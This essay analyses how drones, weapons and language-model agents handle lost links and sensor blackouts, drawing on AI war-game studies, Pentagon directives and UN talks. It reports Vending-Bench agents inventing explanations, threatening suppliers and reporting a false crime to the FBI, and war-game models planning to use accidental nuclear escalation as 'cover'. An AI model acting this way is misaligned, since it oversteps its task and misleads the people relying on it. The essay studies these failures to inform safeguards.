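The drones in Ukraine follow a fallback that someone chose before the flight. An agent built on a large language model may have no set response to a missing signal. Instead, it writes its own account of what has happened and uses that to choose its next step.

### How a guess becomes a premise

A language-model agent runs in a loop. Software sends the model its instructions and recent history, known as the context. The model replies with text that may include a command to do something, such as send an email or check a stock list. The software carries out the command, adds the reply and the result to the history, and starts again.

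Suppose the port battery used an agent like this to watch its radar line. An ordinary timeout would mark the radar as lost and start the programmed fallback. The agent might instead write that the radar has stopped reporting, probably because of an attack. That sentence enters the context next to the sensor data, and unless the designers label it as a guess, the model may treat it as data too. A few steps later the model may drop the "probably" and plan as if an attack had happened. Because the context has limited room, the record of the gap may eventually be lost while later messages keep repeating that there was an attack.

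A badly set timeout fails the same way every time, so engineers can find the error by testing. A language model may explain the same gap differently on each run but, unlike a timer, it can read a maintenance notice or ask the next site what happened.

### A late delivery and a report to the FBI

The clearest examples come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which language-model agents ran a vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It ordered goods by email from suppliers, whose replies another model wrote, and told a second agent to fill the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

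Nine models had five runs each, though Gemini 2.0 Pro's figures may come from a single run, because its average and worst results are identical to the cent. One person also played for five hours and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, but every model had runs that broke down.

Most breakdowns started when the agent told a second agent to restock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods often came later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. In effect, the first agent's timeout was a few hours too short. Waiting for the arrival email or checking the stock again would have solved the problem, but the models did neither.

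| Model | Its account of the problem | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A system failure, and later a financial crime | Declared the business closed and wrote to the FBI |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The supplier had taken the money and sent nothing | Sent legal threats every day |
| o3-mini | The goods had arrived but were unavailable | Looked for someone to fix it, then typed out commands without issuing them for about 1,300 messages |
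| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The money had almost run out | Gave up with about half its starting balance left |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The business had failed | Stopped work, later noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked and made some sales |

In the Sonnet run, unanswered messages made things worse. The model searched for a support team that did not exist, then wrote to an imaginary executive team that it had exhausted all channels "without response". After it declared the business closed, the simulation kept charging the daily fee, and the model reported an "ongoing cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It put the theft at $24 and the money still at risk at $476. These add up to its $500 starting balance, so by its own figures it had counted all the missing money as stolen.

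Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of failing to deliver. It first threatened legal action with 30 days' notice, then cut the notice to one second and raised its demand to $30,926.50 for goods worth $272.50. Checking the stock again would have shown that the goods had arrived.

Running out of memory does not explain the failures well. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation between the day an agent's context filled up and the day it stopped selling. GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it a longer context. This may be because a wrong explanation does more damage the longer it stays in the context, but they did not test this.

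The paper describes these episodes but doesn't count them, so they are little evidence of how common accusations are. When an agent stalled, the simulation sent only an automatic reminder to continue its mission, with no new facts. A human manager, or a stock list with a separate entry for goods in transit, would probably have ended the Haiku dispute on the first day. The yellow display on the Bomb Alarm System similarly distinguished a lost sensor from a nuclear flash.

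These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer test of the same kind, reports that Vending-Bench 2 extends the task to a simulated year and that its Arena version has several agents compete, each with one machine. A better financial result there would not show that a model handles late deliveries more sensibly, since *AutoVend* notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. There seems to be no published count of how often 2026 models respond to a missing delivery by making an accusation.

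### Language models in simulated crises

An unjustified email to the FBI does little harm, but researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries, where the models could choose to go to war.

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early study in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the study had eight copies of a model play eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. Each simulation began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear choices were rare. The models tested are now several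 generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores.

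Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, with a median peak score of 175, but the median rose to 900 in games with one. This matters for blackouts because a crew that has lost its radar usually thinks it has little time. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

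Under the game's rules, a nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. The side that made the move learned that the escalation was unintended, but its opponent saw only the resulting action. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. According to the main text, they caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, though some footnotes describe these as choices. Models sometimes planned to exploit their own accidents. Claude, for example, wrote that its unintended step might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing.

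This is the closest any of these studies comes to an ambiguous cause. It still differs from a blackout because the opponent sees an action that really happened and does not have to interpret missing data. Payne also did not run matching games in which the opponent learned about the accident, so his results can't show how much the uncertainty added to the escalation.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of long games. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put each version to the models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Almost all of those were threats, and use stayed below 2%.

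The more worrying result for anyone who wants advice from such a model is that its advice often changed between runs. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A commander who asked only once would not know whether another run would have given different advice.

Few studies compare models with people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the study as finding the models significantly more aggressive, while Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that they can be. The two 2026 studies had no human players, so they cannot show whether people in the same position would have escalated less.

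### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study that varies sensor loss or broken communications while holding the rest of a crisis fixed, though some scenarios mention such losses. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a surprise attack disrupts a country's early-warning systems, but the researchers tell the model who attacked, and they vary the region where the war takes place. Jensen and colleagues vary the state the model advises and the wording around the decision.

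The right experiment would give models the same crisis several times and change only the report about one sensor:

| Version | What the model learns about the northern radar |
|---|---|
| Working link | Data are arriving normally and show nothing unusual |
| Reported fault | Data stopped at 02:14, after the radar reported a failed power supply |
| Unexplained blackout | Data stopped at 02:14, with no fault message |
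| Confirmed jamming | Data stopped at 02:14, and two other stations traced a jamming signal to the opponent's territory |

The last three versions remove exactly the same data, so any difference between them comes from the stated cause. Researchers could then calculate how far a model treats an unexplained blackout as hostile:

h = (U − F) / (J − F)

F, U and J are the average escalation scores after a reported fault, an unexplained blackout and confirmed jamming. An h near 0 means the model responds to the blackout as it would to a fault, and an h near 1 means it responds as it would to confirmed jamming. The measure works only if J is clearly higher than F.

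As with the port battery, the right reading of a silence depends on how often the link fails by itself and how likely an attack is, so the prompt should state both. A sensible model would have an h close to 0 in the quiet version and a higher h in the crisis version.

The actions available to the model also matter. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions offered no option to ask for more information. The new experiment should let the model test the line, call another site or wait, and should record whether it checks anything before taking a hostile step.

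*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) is a good template for the blackout experiment. Chupilkin described a possible war through five features, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, set each to low or high, and asked 20 models about all 32 combinations, ten times each under two conditions. The blackout experiment could also have 32 versions, combining its four sensor reports with a quiet or tense background, a deadline or none, and the presence or absence of a statement that this is a test. With 20 scenarios and ten runs of each version, each model would give 6,400 answers. Eight models would give 51,200, less than a seventh of the number that Jensen and colleagues collected.

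A second part would test whether the model's own explanation of the blackout drives the escalation. The crisis would continue for several turns after the blackout, and the software would keep the explanation in the context in some runs, delete it in others, and replace it with "cause unknown" in the rest. If models escalated less after the deletion, the explanation was contributing to the escalation. Finally, the radar would come back online and show normal data, to test whether the model stands down or, like the Haiku agent, continues its accusation.

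Military officers should answer the same questions. Without their answers, a high h would show that a model is quick to suspect an attack, but not that it is quicker than the people it advises. Testing officers is feasible because researchers have already run war games with human players about attacks on nuclear communications.

### Artificial crises and sensitive prompts

Critics can fairly say that none of this resembles a real war, and Payne himself calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. His rules also reward escalation, because the side that takes the more severe action each turn gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. A player that never makes a concession may just be trying to win. I therefore put little weight on the 86% and 79% figures as predictions of what a model would advise a government to do.

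*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) had models assess the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict using only what was known at each moment. The models often reasoned well about military posture and material limits, but were less reliable when several actors had unclear political aims. An unexplained blackout in a crisis is closer to the second kind of problem. However, the study tested forecasts and explanations and did not have the models make decisions.

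The models' sensitivity to prompt wording is a more serious difficulty. Chupilkin added a single sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Their average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 100, and it fell for all 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The probability of success had the largest effect in 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 models afterward.

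In that second result, a change of wording altered the differences between conditions as well as the absolute levels. This weakens a common defence of artificial experiments, which is that the differences carry over to real life even if the levels do not. A blackout experiment would need several wordings of each sensor report, and a finding that held for only one of them would be weak evidence.

Sensitivity to prompts is also a reason to run the experiment. A phrase that seems harmless to the person writing a military system's instructions might change how the model explains a silent radar. In Jensen and colleagues' study, sentences stressing a threat to the state's survival and suggesting a nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear choices by up to eight percentage points. Naming a different country made a larger difference, with nuclear choices averaging 31% when the models advised North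 Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

### Advice without control of a weapon

No language model is publicly known to control a weapon directly. That is a strong objection to any claim that a chatbot is about to start a war by itself, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions. It is a weaker objection to concerns about a model that only tells a commander what has happened.

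Armed forces are already buying or building models for that kind of work. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list systems for command, targeting and writing reports, based on public information up to 2024. The list includes two language models at the demonstration stage, Scale AI's Defense Llama in the United States and the Chinese military's ChatBIT. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies. They also note that the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and commanders relies on AI to organise incoming information and is meant to include nuclear command, control and communications.

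More recent signs point the same way. The Pentagon announced a platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025, and a Washington Post headline in March 2026 called Anthropic's Claude "central to U.S. campaign in Iran". Jensen and colleagues cite both as evidence that language models are entering defence work. Neither shows that a model interpreted a lost sensor or chose a target. (Several of these researchers work for Scale AI, which sells a military model, although their results are hardly an advertisement for one.)

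Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not remove the problem. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, now including Russia, have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. The Patriot crew made the final decision in 2003, but the computer had already labelled the Tornado as a missile. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' list of the risks of military AI includes a hypothetical case of commanders deferring to faulty planning advice.

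A language model could supply a more persuasive label than the Patriot's symbol. Suppose a duty officer asks a model to summarise the night's events, and the sensor log shows no data from the northern radar since 02:14. The model writes that the enemy has neutralised the radar, and adds two sentences on why this fits the enemy's known tactics. The explanation sounds like intelligence, and the officer sees no blank screen that might make him doubt it. Software could prevent this particular error by copying the sensor's status, including the words "cause unknown", directly from the log into every summary, where the model cannot change it.

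## Limits on weapons that lose contact with their operators

In 1907, governments at a peace conference in The Hague agreed on a rule for weapons that outlast human control. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies had laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Some drifted away and went on sinking merchant ships after the war. Article 1 of the conference's convention on such mines, in the version that the U.S. Department of State publishes, forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become "harmless one hour at most" after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

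A mine built to this rule becomes harmless regardless of why control ended, so it cannot misclassify an accident as an attack. A clock can disarm it, or a plug can slowly dissolve in seawater and let it sink. The port battery's designers cannot copy this as easily, because a battery that shuts down an hour after losing contact may leave the port undefended, while a navy loses little when a drifting mine goes dead.

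The convention is more lenient toward anchored mines, which may stay dangerous while they are moored, even with nobody watching. This is presumably because the navy that laid them still knows where they are. A drone without a link raises the same concern as a drifting mine, since it may end up somewhere nobody chose.

The one-hour deadline set in 1907 would be far too long for a drone. A mine drifting at two knots travels less than four kilometres in an hour, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers that distance in just over two minutes. The Ukrainian drones that use target lock usually finish an attack long before an hour is up, so the deadline would hardly restrict them.

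The convention binds the parties to a war only if every belligerent has joined it, and *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College study, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure rather than to contact. But the study finds that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

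### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The nearest American equivalent is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. One sentence in the 2012 version covered semi-autonomous weapons on drones and other unmanned platforms. Such weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected, and engineers had to design them not to select and attack new targets by themselves during "degraded or lost communications."

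The sentence allowed a drone to finish an attack on a target that its operator had already selected, so target lock would have complied. It did not cover weapons on crewed ships and aircraft, or weapons that the Pentagon had approved as fully autonomous. The directive also does not apply to mines.

Selection can be hard to define. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that its software had then picked a specific target, apparently the propane tanks. The account does not suggest that the drone had lost contact with its operators. But if an American drone had done the same after losing contact, lawyers could have disagreed about whether the operator had selected the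 target by choosing the station or the software had selected it by choosing the tanks.

A new version of the directive took effect in January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls it the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the sentence on lost communications. In its announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon nevertheless said that the core of the directive "remains unchanged".

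| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that loses its link | Must not select and attack new targets | No separate rule, but a mode for selecting new targets makes the weapon autonomous |
| Supervised defences that need no special senior approval | Defence of manned installations, and onboard defence of manned platforms | Also networked weapons located away from the site they defend, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
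| When a weapon must stop or ask its operator | When it cannot finish within the intended time | When it cannot finish within the intended time, area or other constraints |

The deletion probably changed less than it seems to. Under the 2023 text, a drone that looks for its own targets after losing its link counts as having an autonomous mode. Unless it is exempt, three senior officials, or the officials who replace them in the process, must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The old sentence was never an absolute ban, because the 2012 version let senior officials approve weapons outside its standard limits.

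But the old sentence gave engineers a clear default, which they now have to infer from a definition and an exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The change to supervised defences matters more for something like the port battery. If its launchers stand some distance from the port, their operator supervises them over a link that can fail. By definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even after a failure. The directive's definition of failure includes degraded communications and jamming, as it did in 2012, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Together, these definitions imply that a launcher that nobody can stop once its link fails does not qualify as supervised. But the directive does not state this or specify what the launcher should do then.

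### When a weapon must stop or ask

The directive requires every weapon it covers to complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. If it has also lost its link, it cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

A weapon that loses its link must break off the attack only if continuing would violate one of its constraints. Suppose an operator allows a drone five minutes and a square kilometre to attack a particular truck. If the link fails after one minute, the drone can continue for four more. It must break off when the time runs out or the truck leaves the area, even if its camera still has a clear view of the truck.

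Jamming can defeat the area limit more easily than the time limit. An onboard clock keeps running even when the radio is jammed, but a drone that has lost satellite navigation may be unable to detect that it has left the area. Its designers could program it to calculate a circle around its last reliable position, with a radius equal to the farthest it might have drifted since, and to stop when that circle touches the boundary.

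Under the directive's definition of failure, designers must reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. This does not require the lowest possible risk, or mean never engaging targets. The Pentagon can therefore accept a drone that sometimes hits something its operator would have spared, if officials judge the risk acceptable.

The directive may be revised again soon. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). That deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have become public by late November. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), though a panel's approval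 does not make them law.

Other American policy is moving towards looser supervision. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the targeting doctrine the military approved in April 2026 envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Losing contact is more dangerous when an operator only monitors a weapon, because the weapon can carry on without waiting for approval.

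### A dropped link that comes back

Both versions of the directive leave open what happens when the link returns. Burak Oktenli addresses this in the August 2026 Modern War Institute piece that introduced the term "permission state". He argues that a weapon should lose a permission at once when the evidence for it fails, and regain it only after the evidence has held up for some time, another source has confirmed it, or the operator has given new input. The right combination depends on the mission.

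Without a rule for recovery, the weapon may repeatedly gain and lose permission as its evidence hovers around a threshold. Engineers prevent similar behaviour in thermostats with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching off and switching back on. They can also add a dwell time, a minimum period in one state before the next change. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), on software agents in business computing, cites a result from control theory that explains the need for a dwell time. A system that switches too quickly between several stable modes can become unstable, but stays stable if it remains long enough, on average, in each.

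Suppose a loitering munition rates the link to its operator from 0 to 100. A simple design permits an attack whenever the rating is at least 60. A more cautious design also withdraws permission below 60, but restores it only after the rating has stayed at 80 or more for 30 seconds. Each rating in the table lasts until the next row.

| Time | Link rating | Simple design | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|---|
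| 0 seconds | 95 | May attack | May attack |
| 10 seconds | 20 | May not attack | May not attack |
| 40 seconds | 70 | May attack | May not attack, because 70 is below 80 |
| 45 seconds | 85 | May attack | May not attack, but starts a 30-second count |
| 52 seconds | 15 | May not attack | May not attack, and the count returns to zero |
| 90 seconds | 90 | May attack | May not attack, but starts a new count |
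| 120 seconds | 90 | May attack | May attack |

In the simple design, the brief recovery gives the munition permission to attack for 12 seconds, enough to fly about 330 metres at 100 kilometres per hour. Two thresholds without the waiting period would reduce this to seven seconds. Adding the waiting period removes those seven seconds, but it also bars the munition from attacking for 30 seconds after the final recovery, even though the link is good.

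Oktenli also wants the software to tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. Suppose the operator approved an attack on a truck before the link first dropped, and the munition's camera then lost the truck behind a house. At 120 seconds the camera detects a truck again. Even though the link has recovered, the old approval should not carry over, because this may be a different vehicle.

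*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) proposes a similar rule for software agents in business systems. An agent may work from old information, but its result takes effect only after a fresh check with a central authority. If the agent cannot reach that authority, the work pauses. The paper relies on backup systems to deal with such pauses and rejects letting the agent act on stored permission. A pause is easier to accept for a bank transfer, which can be completed an hour later, than for a battery with missiles approaching.

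In an earlier Modern War Institute article, from June 2026, Oktenli proposes placing the check outside the AI model that suggests an action, ideally in hardware the model does not control, because an enemy who can feed the model false information may cause it to treat an attack as allowed. Before a high-stakes action, the weapon would wait for authorisation for a limited time and abort if none came. Silence would therefore count as refusal, whereas on the *Gettysburg* silence from a superior counted as consent.

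### What a jammer gains

The main military objection to these rules is that they give an enemy a reason to jam constantly. Oktenli replies that a jammed weapon would keep its non-lethal functions, such as tracking a target and relaying its position, and could still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

The first part of the reply works well for a reconnaissance drone or a reusable aircraft. If the aircraft can still send a target's position, a commander can use a different weapon, and a jammer that transmits continuously reveals its location. The argument works less well for a cheap single-use munition with 20 minutes of fuel, which may have no other weapon to pass the target to and no way to land.

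The second part allows for some of the objection, since the weapon would still attack without a link. This is reasonable for a battery defending itself against incoming missiles that its own radar and infrared camera both detect. A truck on a road used by civilians is a much harder case, because several sensors may identify it as a truck without showing whose it is. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a munition near civilians.

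The cautious design also has a weakness that he does not address directly. An enemy could send a one-second burst of jamming every 25 seconds, strong enough to push the link rating below 60. Each burst would reset the 30-second count, so the munition would never regain permission to attack, even though the jammer transmits only 4% of the time. The simple design would lose permission for about a second per burst and could attack during the other 24 seconds.

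So a long waiting period stops an enemy from switching the weapon's permission on, but makes it much easier to keep that permission off. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. The best remedy in his proposal is fresh operator input. During one of the 24-second gaps, the operator could check the current picture and authorise one attack without waiting for the count to finish.

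Designers can also be too quick to withdraw permission. In a 2004 trial over an internet connection between Switzerland and Japan, about 0.4% of heartbeats never arrived. If a weapon received one heartbeat a second with that loss rate, lost permission after a single miss and needed 30 in a row to regain it, it would be without permission about 11% of the time on a healthy link. This assumes that losses are independent, but in the trial they came in runs, which would mean fewer interruptions. Tolerating one missed heartbeat would prevent many of these interruptions, but the weapon would react a second later to a real loss of contact.

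### What other safeguards catch and miss

Hysteresis helps only after the software has detected that the link has failed. The simplest measure for the port battery is an explicit "unknown" state, like the separate outage signal on the Bomb Alarm System. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents that keep a memory between tasks, describes an agent that halts whenever it cannot confirm that it has current authority for an action, then runs a recovery procedure. An "unknown" state stops the battery from recording a guess as a fact, but it does not catch wrong data that look normal. The *Gettysburg*'s display sometimes showed old IFF replies, and these would have counted as "working". A time stamp on each item would help identify such old data. A crew that sees "unknown" every day may also stop paying attention to it.

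A radar can sign its health messages with a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. Each message also includes the time or a counter, so that an enemy cannot replay a recorded "all well". The battery can then reject a forged report that the radar is healthy, or a forged report of a harmless fault meant to cover an attack. Signing doesn't help when no message arrives, and it won't expose an intruder who controls the radar's own computer and its key. It also adds another way to lose contact, because the battery would reject genuine messages from a working radar whose key had expired.

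Some equipment, including home internet modems, stores enough energy to send a last message when its power fails. Engineers call this a "dying gasp". If the hill radar sent one, the crew could tell a power cut from many other causes of silence. But a cut cable would stop the message, and a saboteur can also switch off the power.

Confirmation from a different kind of sensor catches faults that affect only one type. During the solar storm of 1967, another radar on the same frequency would have been as useless as the first three, but an infrared sensor would not have picked up the radio noise. Sensors that work on different principles can still share a power supply, a data line or the software that combines their readings. They also differ in what they can detect, so a blank infrared image in fog does not confirm that the sky is empty.

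Separate routing protects against a single cut cable or a relay station failure like the one in 1961, but not against a faulty software update installed on both routes' equipment. A telephone company may also move two leased lines into one trench during repairs without anyone in the armed forces noticing. Engineers would therefore have to trace the actual routes regularly, and even an annual check could miss a change for months.

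If all these measures fail to identify the cause, a reversible first response limits the damage. Oktenli's June article proposes letting a weapon collect more data or change position by itself, but requiring a person to authorise any strike that risks irreversible harm. For the battery, the first response might be to test the line and alert the crew. This works for innocent faults that clear up or become apparent within minutes, but in a real attack the battery may lose its only chance to fire.

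### Tests with the feeds cut

The best way to find out whether these safeguards work together is to cut the feeds on purpose. A system with six feeds has 64 combinations of working and failed feeds. Testing each combination before target selection, after it and just before impact gives 192 cases, and running each case with and without a brief recovery doubles that to 384. A simulator can run them all, and a field test can cover the most dangerous.

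Such tests would reveal circuits like those that reportedly turned two bomb alarms red in 1965, but they are worse at predicting what a crew will do. Crews who know that a test is under way have little reason to suspect an enemy, so their calm response to a blank screen is weak evidence that they would stay calm in a crisis. Testers could include unannounced outages in a longer exercise, provided that nobody has live weapons.

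US policy requires much of this in general terms. Under the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense must test weapons in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who use feasible countermeasures, and must analyse unexpected behaviour. It must also repeatedly test their resistance to cyberattack. The directive's testing section does not specifically require testers to cut the operator's link.

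One provision of the directive closely fits Oktenli's recovery rule. The directive uses "operating state" for a variable that reflects the system's status, and "state transition matrix" for a description of how the system can move between states. After a weapon's first operational tests, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order additional tests of each new or revised state. Changes to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. Reducing the munition's waiting period from 30 seconds to five would change how it moves from "may not attack" to "may attack", so it could reasonably count as a change to the matrix even though it alters only one number in the software.

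According to Oktenli's August article, a newer manual, 5000.101, calls for testing of failed and degraded states throughout a system's life, including under electronic attack. He argues that the Pentagon still has no explicit standard for recording how a weapon's permissions change during a test. He proposes that testers plot these permissions while jamming, deceiving or interrupting the sensors, and check whether pulsed interference can make them switch back and forth. This would take little extra work, since the software must already track these permissions.

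Pressure to field weapons quickly could weaken such testing. Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum also tells officials to grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Reusing good test results makes sense, but a weapon's behaviour after losing its link depends partly on local radio conditions, so officials should treat a move from a test range with little radio traffic to a crowded port as a material change.

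### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts has been working on a draft. The version in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* would have states limit a weapon's autonomous operation by type of target, duration, area and number of engagements. Under this draft, a weapon must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and states must ensure that it "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

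The "and/or" matters when a link fails, because an off switch that relies on a radio command stops working, while a self-deactivation mechanism can still work. A state could comply by fitting only the radio switch, even though nobody could then stop the weapon during a blackout. The clause also sets no deadline like the one-hour limit of 1907, and it does not make loss of contact a trigger for deactivation. The limits on duration and area would still apply, much like the American directive's rule on ending an engagement.

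The experts spent much of 2026 on other wording. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that the chair replaced "user" with "operator" and moved the passage on human judgement and control into the part of the draft with obligations specific to autonomous weapons. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains a change that would require a weapon's effects to be predictable, as well as its operation. That could cover lost links indirectly, since a commander can hardly predict a weapon's effects without knowing what it will do when it loses contact. At another meeting, a delegate asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to a United Nations transcript.

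In September 2026 states agreed on basic elements of a definition of autonomous weapons. At the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, they gave the expert group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

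The wording reflects a disagreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the convention's consensus rule, a single state can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate".

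News accounts of the conference mention no decision on lost communications. The experts could still close the gap by changing "and/or" to "and", and by requiring a stated time limit for each weapon after it loses contact. Russia and Ukraine would probably resist a short limit while jamming is so common at the front. A limit would also be difficult to verify, because although an inspector could open a mine and look at its clock, an army can change a drone's waiting time with a software update after the inspection.

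## Cutting another state's communications, and agreements to report interference

A time limit on a drone reduces the harm after its link fails. Governments can also act earlier by cutting fewer of their opponents' links and by agreeing to tell each other when something disturbs a warning system. Both steps matter most between nuclear powers, because a government that loses its warning radars may have only minutes to decide whether someone is trying to disarm it.

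### Communications as collateral damage

Paul Bracken, who teaches management and political science at Yale, argues that planners should weigh damage to a nuclear opponent's communications as seriously as harm to civilians. His argument appears in the Nautilus Institute paper that distinguishes intended disruption from the side effects of attacks on other targets. Fifty years earlier, he writes, people argued that large-scale civilian losses would always be part of war, but now every American plan or briefing for senior leaders has an annex on expected civilian harm. There is no similar assessment for communications, although the armed forces fully expect to attack them. A president could therefore approve a strike as conventional without learning that it would also cut the enemy's communications with its nuclear forces.

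Bracken wants leaders to know whether disruption is the purpose of an attack or a side effect, and to think soberly about the consequences before they accept either. He does not propose a ban. Suppose an attacker wants to silence the port battery, whose orders pass through a telephone exchange in the city. Bombing the exchange would work, but the exchange may also carry calls between the capital and a missile-submarine base. Leaders who knew this might decide to bomb the launchers instead, even if that meant losing more aircraft.

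His main example of unintended disruption is the attack of 11 September 2001. The hijackers wanted to destroy symbols of American power, but they also disrupted the government's communications. NORAD asked three times for someone from the FAA to join the Pentagon's emergency conference call. A representative joined 14 minutes after the first request and knew nothing about emergency procedures. President Bush's aircraft was on its way to refuel at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where an unrelated exercise involved loading live nuclear warheads onto B-52s. President Putin wanted to know why American forces were raising their alert level. The White House could not connect him to Bush, but he did speak to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser.

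The comparison with civilians is more useful as a planning routine than as a moral claim. A civilian's death is a harm in itself, while a cut cable is dangerous here mainly because of what the enemy may conclude from it. Damage to communications is also harder to estimate. Planners can count the houses around a target in a photograph, but the circuits inside an exchange are usually secret, and in 1961 even SAC did not know that its own lines met at one point. Bracken's distinction doesn't help the victim, who still can't tell which kind of attack has occurred.

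### Satellites and radars with two jobs

A Carnegie Endowment report with Russian and Chinese authors uses "entanglement" for several overlaps between nuclear and conventional forces. Some missiles can carry either kind of warhead, the two kinds of force may share support structures, and conventional weapons can threaten nuclear command systems. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts Barry Posen's book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) and Caitlin Talmadge's 2017 article on a conventional war with China among the most important works on entanglement.

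A satellite that warns of nuclear missiles may also detect conventional ones, and a single communications network may carry orders to both nuclear and conventional forces. A conventional attack on such a system damages the enemy's nuclear command system even if the attacker only wanted to weaken conventional operations. James Acton, a nuclear-policy specialist at Carnegie, calls this an "incidental attack" in *For Better or for Worse* (2019).

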